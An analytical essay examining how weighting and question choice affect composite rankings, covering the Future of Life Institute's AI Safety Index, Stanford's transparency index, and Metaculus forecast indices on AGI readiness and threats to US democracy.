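The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, publishes the best-known rating of developers' safety practice. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven experts in AI research and governance read evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The final scores are averages of their grades, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

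The indicators have no stated weights. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count within its domain. The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven reviewers behind a C agreed or were split between B and D. The researchers who tested the Paris panel's weights needed this information. It matters most where scores are close. Z.ai has 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud has 0.87. If the domains count equally, one reviewer raising one of Alibaba's domain grades from D− to D+ would add 0.014 to its score and could put it ahead.

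The published domain grades allow a test of the domain weights. The Institute appears to round grades down, since it gives OpenAI a C for a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 of a C+. All nine overall scores are consistent with equal domain weights and this rounding. The last three columns below are approximate because they use the value of each letter grade.

| Company | Published score | Published rank | Equal weights | Half the weight on current harms | No weight on current harms |
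|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 (tied) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 (tied) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than the other six companies in every domain, so these 18 of the 36 pairs keep their order under any weights. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, though the Institute reports that OpenAI narrowly leads on risk assessment. If the other domains had equal weights, OpenAI would pass Anthropic only if risk assessment had more than about 41 per cent of the total weight, even in the worst case for Anthropic that is consistent with the letter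 grades.

The order from fourth to eighth place depends heavily on the weight given to current harms. This domain includes benchmark tests of how safely models behave, along with privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba have a C− there, Meta and DeepSeek a D−, and xAI an F. If the other domains share the remaining weight equally, Alibaba takes fourth place from Meta once current harms has about 39 per cent of the weight, and xAI overtakes Z.ai if current harms has less than about 10 per cent. Across the nine companies, grades for current harms correlate less strongly with grades in the other five domains (0.60 to 0.79) than those domains correlate with one another (0.85 or more). A geometric mean would give six companies an overall score of zero because they have an F for existential safety. That F covers any score below 0.7, so the zeros would provide little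 information about the companies.

Earlier editions show a similar division between a stable top and a changeable middle. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked the same three companies at the top in the same order. In the winter edition, the five companies below them were within 0.19 points of each other. Between that edition and summer 2026, five of the 28 pairs among the eight companies in both editions changed order (a Kendall distance of 0.18), and every change was between companies in that lower group. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in summer 2025, 1.02 in winter 2025 and 0.47 in summer 2026. The two indicators added in summer 2026, on incidents and military use, don't explain xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Both belong to the current harms domain, where xAI already had an F, and its grades fell in four other domains.

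Answering the Institute's survey may account for part of the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and they hold the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also fills gaps in the evidence and counts as an indicator. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, didn't answer. It told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That complaint is about which indicators belong in the index, so reweighting the six domains can't settle it.

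*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rates 13 developers on a narrower quality, how much they disclose. The nine US companies score higher on average than the four non-US companies, but the difference comes from the "downstream" domain, which covers what happens after release. In the "upstream" domain, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earn about five times as many points on average as the rest. Shifting weight from downstream to upstream would therefore narrow the national gap and favour business suppliers.

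### Capability, compute and safety

The table lists each company's safety score beside the capability score of its best model, so that readers can check whether the two rise together across companies. The capability scores come from the MEO Advisors copy of 7 June, four days after the Safety Index stopped collecting evidence.

| Company | Best model, Intelligence Index 4.0 | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
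| Anthropic | 61.4 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 60.2 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 57.2 | 2.01 |
| Alibaba | 56.6 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 53.2 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 51.5 | 0.47 |
| Z.ai | 51.5 or less | 0.88 |

The first six companies are in the same order on both measures, so any weighted average of the two would rank them the same way. Z.ai is an exception because its best model scored no higher than DeepSeek's, but its safety score was just above Alibaba's. With Z.ai included, the rank correlation is 0.79. Meta is another exception, based on slightly later figures. In July, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's new model 51 and xAI's 54, while Meta's safety score was twice xAI's.

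This agreement doesn't mean that making a model more capable makes its developer safer. The Safety Index mostly grades what companies do and disclose, and a large, well-funded company can afford both strong models and a safety team. Over time, capability scores have risen while safety scores have fallen slightly. On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, the best model's score rose from 51 in January to 60.2 in June for OpenAI, from 49 to 61.4 for Anthropic, and from 48 to 57.2 for Google. Between the winter and summer editions of the Safety Index, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, Anthropic's from 2.67 to 2.66, and Google's from 2.08 to 2.01. An index that combined capability and safety could therefore rank companies stably, even if its weights determined whether it rose or fell over time.

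Compute is harder to fit into such an index because it is an input to capability. If two developers reach the same capability with different amounts of compute, a positive weight on compute ranks the less efficient one higher. Someone studying how closely compute and capability are related should also measure them separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses neither compute nor release dates to estimate capability, so researchers can compare its estimates with either one without having built the relationship into the estimates.

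A builder could still add compute to the two measures in the table, capability and safety. Suppose the builder rescales all three by min-max across the first six companies, gives compute some of the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two. Assume, only for this calculation, that xAI has the most compute of the six. If Alibaba had the least, xAI would pass it once compute had more than 18 per cent of the weight. If Anthropic had the least instead, compute would need about 47 per cent of the weight for xAI to pass Anthropic. With three equal weights, adding compute could therefore put xAI above Alibaba but not above Anthropic.

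## Whether forecast indices of AI readiness are stable

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, publishes an AGI Readiness Index that gives one number for how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030. Because the index doesn't rank anything, Kendall distance, which measures changes in ranking, doesn't apply. New weights can still change the index's level, its sign, and whether it rises or falls when forecasts change.

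### From a workshop to a number

The index began at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. As Hickman (2025) explains in *Announcing Indexes*, workshop participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived. They criticised and defended one another's questions and narrowed them to eight. They disagreed about how likely each event was, how much the questions overlapped and what readiness meant.

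Each participant also distributed ten points among the questions, a small version of budget allocation. Two questions tied for first place. One was about legislation requiring AI companies to undergo outside audits, be transparent and comply with their responsible scaling policies, which are their own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents. Hickman's account leaves unclear whether participants spread their points over the final eight questions or over a longer list from which the eight were chosen. If the list was longer, the points determined both which questions were kept and how they were weighted, and anyone whose favourites were dropped had less influence on the final weights.

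Each question's weight in this index has a size, which is how informative the question is compared with the others, and a sign, which is whether a Yes should raise or lower the index. The index is the weighted average of the questions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Hickman calls it "in some sense" a forecast of what the index will be when all the questions have resolved, meaning their answers are known.

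Her example uses the workshop's tentative weights and fake forecasts. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* gives its current value, questions and weights in a live display, not in its description. A full recalculation would need the data from that display, so the one below uses invented figures.

The forecasts for two relevant questions date from October 2025 and are now a year old. In *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025), which Metaculus labels as part of the index, 49 forecasters put the chance at 60 per cent. In Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), which matches one of the workshop's two favourites, 37 forecasters put the chance at 58.5 per cent.

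The workshop participants assumed that AGI arrives in 2030, but neither question includes that assumption. These forecasts could therefore understate readiness in a world with AGI in 2030, because governments might act faster if they saw AGI coming, or overstate it, because AGI might come too quickly for anyone to prepare.

### What a change of weight does

Let $p_i$ be the probability of a Yes on question $i$, $s_i$ its sign (1 if Yes is good, −1 if it is bad) and $w_i$ the size of its weight, with the sizes summing to 1. The simplest formula that fits Hickman's description is

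$$I=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad v_i=100\,s_i\,(2p_i-1)$$

A good event with a probability of 90 per cent then has a value of 80, and one with a probability of 10 per cent has a value of −80. If a share $d$ of the total weight moves from question $i$ to question $j$, the index changes by

$$\Delta I=d\,(v_j-v_i)$$

Moving 10 per cent of the weight from the 90 per cent question to the 10 per cent question lowers the index by 16 points.

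Hickman doesn't specify how probabilities become points on the scale, so the 16 is an inference. A builder could instead average the signed probabilities, $100\sum_i w_i s_i p_i$, and the same shift would then lower the index by only 8 points. If all eight questions were about good events with a probability of 30 per cent, the first formula would give −40 and the second would give 30. The first fits better because it runs from −100 to 100 whatever the signs are, while the second could never go below zero here. With fixed weights the two move in the same direction, but to interpret a positive number, a reader needs to know which formula Metaculus uses.

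The first formula gives the incident list a value of 17. It gives the release of an unevaluated model a value of −20, assuming that a Yes counts against readiness. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the incident list to the release indicator would lower the index by 3.7 points.

That is a small change because both forecasts are close to 50 per cent. The workshop favoured uncertain questions, since asking an oracle something you already know would waste the question. The index therefore probably started in the range where weights matter least. The weights will matter more as questions resolve. Once every question has resolved, each value is either 100 or −100, so moving a tenth of the weight from a good answer to a bad one lowers the index by 20 points.

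### An invented readiness index

The questions, weights and forecasts in this table are invented. The last column gives the index after dropping that row's question and rescaling the other weights.

| Question | Weight | A Yes is | Chance of Yes | Value | Index without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | good | 60% | 20 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.20 | good | 25% | −50 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | good | 80% | 60 | −12.9 |
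| 4 | 0.15 | bad | 60% | −20 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.10 | good | 10% | −80 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 0.10 | good | 55% | 10 | −3.3 |
| 7 | 0.05 | bad | 20% | 60 | −5.3 |
| 8 | 0.05 | good | 70% | 40 | −4.2 |

The index is −2 with these weights and 5 with equal weights. Dropping one question changes the index to between −12.9 and 10, depending on which question it is, and dropping question 2, 4 or 5 makes it positive.

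For random weights there is a formula. If the weights favour no question in advance, the index averages its equal-weight value, and its standard deviation is

$$\operatorname{SD}(I)=\frac{c\,\sigma_v}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the questions' values, $n$ is the number of questions and $c$ is Rozeboom's measure of how uneven the weights are. Here $\sigma_v$ is 48. Shuffling the table's own weights among the eight questions ($c$ = 0.45) gives a standard deviation of 8 points. Drawing weights so that every possible set is equally likely ($c$ about 0.88) gives 16 points, and the index is negative in 36 per cent of draws. I wouldn't read anything into the sign of an index like this one.

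The direction of the index's movement is just as sensitive to the weights when forecasts move in opposite directions. Suppose question 3 rises from 80 to 90 per cent and question 2 falls from 25 to 16 per cent. The index falls by 0.6 points with the table's weights but rises by 0.25 points with equal weights.

### Questions that resolve together

The workshop participants wanted questions that were as independent of one another as possible. Correlation between answers does not change the expected index, because the average of a weighted sum depends only on the average of each part. It does affect how far the final index is likely to fall from its expected value, because the variance of a weighted sum rises with the correlations between its parts. Each question ends at 100 or −100, so the standard deviation of its final value is $200\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$.

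Each row below is for an index of eight equally weighted questions, each with a 50 per cent chance of a good answer. The expected index is zero in every row.

| Correlation between every pair | Standard deviation of the final index | Chance that at least six of the eight answers are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 14% |
| 1/3 | 65 | 33% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% |

The middle row assumes that every number of good answers, from none to eight, is equally likely. The final index is then at least 50 in a third of cases, and −50 or lower in another third. An index of zero can therefore mean that the world will almost certainly be half ready, or that it will be either fully ready or not ready at all. These two situations call for different preparations, but forecasts on separate questions can't distinguish them.

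Two of the workshop's themes look correlated, because a law requiring third-party audits would make a developer less likely to release a frontier model in 2029 without an outside evaluation. News that such a law had passed would move both forecasts in the good direction, so the index would rise by more than the weight on the law alone suggests. Negative correlations would narrow the range instead, but few seem likely among measures that the same governments and companies would take for the same reasons.

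### Two other indices

In July 2026 Metaculus listed two more indices, the AI Diffusion Index with 21 questions and the U.S. Democracy Threat Index with 40. It did not list two others that Hickman had announced as in preparation, one on AI for the public good and one on China's capabilities.

The AI Diffusion Index is about how quickly society will integrate AI through 2030. One question from the AI Diffusion community shows difficulties that such an index can have, whether or not the index includes it. In October 2025, the estimate in Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025) was that 75.4 per cent would call their deployment "mature" in 2029, but only three people had made forecasts. Metaculus explains that its headline forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. With only three forecasters, a single newcomer can therefore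 move it a long way.

The other difficulty is that 75.4 per cent is a share of business leaders, not a probability. To include it, a builder has to decide which shares count as −100 and 100. If 0 per cent counts as −100 and 100 per cent as 100, its value is 51. If the builder considers anything below 50 per cent a complete failure, and so sets −100 at 50 per cent, its value is 2.

Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) has no stated weights to dispute. Its value is the average probability of 39 events that would threaten American democracy. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, chose the events and leaves a fortieth question, about how experts will rate American democracy, out of the average. Forecasters answer each question separately for 2025–26 and 2027–28.

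Enough forecasts are public for a partial test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* puts the index for 2027–28 at 39 per cent. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives many of the individual forecasts for the 38 questions that remained as of August 2026. The results below are approximate because the two sources' figures may be from different dates.

| Change to the 2027–28 index | Result |
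|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Drop the likeliest event (95%) | 37.5% |
| Double the weight of the eight likeliest events | 46% |
| Use the AI forecaster FutureSearch | 42% |
| Use the AI forecaster Mantic | 34% |
| Use the AI forecaster Preseen | 31% |

No single question affects the index much, because each has less than 3 per cent of the weight. Doubling the weights of the eight most likely events raises the index by about 7 points, the most that doubling any eight weights could add. The three AI forecasters differ by 11 points using the same questions and weights, so the choice of forecaster can affect this index as much as a substantial change of weights.

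### Disputes over the questions

The index weights its questions equally, and critics have focused on which questions it includes. Larks, a commenter on Metaculus's announcement, argued that left-wing academics had listed things they expected the current administration to do and left out questions that would reflect badly on the previous one. Metaculus promised to reconsider the label "nonpartisan", but replied that Bright Line Watch has also harshly criticised the Biden administration and that outlets across the political spectrum cite its work.

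Scott Alexander argues more generally in Astral Codex Ten that readers have to trust the people who choose the questions, even if those people are fair, and he finds this disappointing in an index that otherwise depends on open forecasting. His example is a bribery question that mentions payments through a cryptocurrency, a route so far associated with one party. The question's writers might have thought harder about that party's forms of corruption than about the other's, and nobody could prove whether they had.

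He therefore gives little weight to the index's figures for 2021 to 2024, which Metaculus filled in afterwards by checking which of the events had already happened. People who write questions in 2025 may pass over familiar events and look for new dangers, which would make earlier years look safer. He trusts comparisons between later periods more, provided the questions stay the same, because the people who wrote them couldn't have fitted them to events that hadn't happened yet.

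Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised problems with individual questions. One worried that the index was "too sensitive to question choice" to give early warning, because it had no question about convicting a presidential candidate of a crime that prosecutors normally ignore. Another replied that a similar question existed and had resolved Yes for 2023–24. A third pointed out that removing an opponent from the ballot can be legally correct, for instance if the opponent doesn't meet a residency requirement.

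A consistent slant in the choice of questions has a much larger effect than any one question. Adding five questions about near-certain events to a set of 39 that averages 39 per cent would raise the average to 46 per cent, as would doubling the eight largest contributions. The Readiness Index is more sensitive to the choice of questions because it has only eight. A ninth question, weighted equally, would have 11 per cent of the total weight.

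### Why an index moves

Hickman writes that a rise in the index means forecasters are more optimistic about 2030 than they were before. That is true if the questions stay the same and the rise comes from new forecasts. Forecasts can move a lot. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) asks what share of experts will consider alignment techniques sufficient. The estimate was 23.6 per cent in January 2025, with 14 forecasters, 30.6 per cent in July, with 33 forecasters, and 40.6 per cent by September. If the estimate for a question with an eighth of the weight rose that far on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, it would add about 4 points to the index.

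Even then, the cause may be a change in who is forecasting. The Democracy Threat Index for 2027–28 peaked at 47 per cent in November and December 2025, began to fall in mid-December and settled at 39 per cent. Alexander suggests that the fall might be explained by reassuring special elections or a grand jury's refusal to indict an opponent of the president. But Bright Line Watch launched the index on 11 December, and Metaculus began counting forecasts towards a $10,000 prize the next day. New forecasters with a reason to be accurate could have lowered the average even without reassuring news.

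Forecasts also change as time passes. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening within a year, and the risk is the same every day. If it hasn't happened after six months, the chance for the remaining six is 16 per cent. The event also had a 16 per cent chance of happening in the first six months, which would have raised the forecast to 100 per cent, so on average the forecast stays at 30 per cent. Someone who looks only at the unresolved questions will see forecasts fall even though the daily risk hasn't changed. Bright Line Watch adjusted its 2025–26 forecasts for the passage of time and found that most had been stable since January, although the unadjusted ones had fallen.

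In a readiness index, the same effect looks like a decline in readiness. Metaculus planned to add a question on whether a global treaty would share the benefits of AI before 2 January 2030. Each month without a treaty should lower that forecast, and therefore the index. The question about unevaluated models covers only releases in 2029, so the passing of time does not shorten its period until that year begins.

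An index can jump when its questions resolve. Eleven of the 37 events in the Democracy Threat Index for 2025–26 had occurred by August 2026, so that index can't end below about 30 per cent. Forecasters had put the chances of two of these events at only 7 and 13 per cent. If a resolved Yes counts as 100 per cent, as in the historical figures, resolving those two questions added almost 5 points to the average. Both events had already happened, and Metaculus resolved the questions after AI forecasters pointed to the evidence, so the jump corrected the index and did not mean that democracy had become less safe that week.

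Adding or removing questions can move an index when no forecast has changed at all. If a new question with value $v$ takes a share $w$ of the weight and the others shrink in proportion, the index $I$ changes by

$$\Delta I=w\,(v-I)$$

Suppose the Readiness Index stood at zero when the treaty question was added, with an eighth of the weight and a 10 per cent chance of a Yes. The index would fall by 10 points that day. The index had eight questions by July 2026, so the treaty question may have been the last of the eight originally planned, but its effect on the series would be the same.

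Removing questions also changes what an index measures. Metaculus annulled a question on whether the government would approve a large merger after a payment to a group linked to the president. It was one of two questions on such payments, so the topic's share of the weight fell from 5.1 per cent to 2.6. Metaculus also wrongly resolved a question on domestic military deployments as Yes, then annulled and relaunched it. If the other 37 questions averaged 38.4 per cent, counting this one as 100 per cent kept the index at 40 until the annulment.

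As with Stanford's shorter list of indicators, the publisher can separate these effects by calculating the index with and without the change on the day it is made, and treating the difference as a break in the series. Alexander makes a more basic request, that Metaculus have a policy on how it will or won't add questions.

### Weights meant to start an argument

Hickman expects objections to the weights in the Readiness Index. "We hope you disagree with these weights!" she writes, adding that an index without any pushback would be a poor one. She says the weights can come from a measure such as value of information or be completely "vibes-based". She wants people to use indices to discuss where the world is heading and which questions are missing. She also worked on the conditional trees study of McCaslin and colleagues, and set out to find useful questions faster, without asking an index's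 creators for conditional forecasts.

This is a good defence of publishing the questions and weights, since people can't argue with a total whose parts they can't see, but it is a weaker defence of the total itself. Someone who disagrees with the weights has no reason to take a rise in the index as a sign that the world is becoming more ready, unless the index also rises under weights they would choose. Metaculus invites such readers to comment. It could also publish each workshop participant's ten points, so that readers could see whether the sign of the index and its direction since January 2025 depend on whose weights are used.
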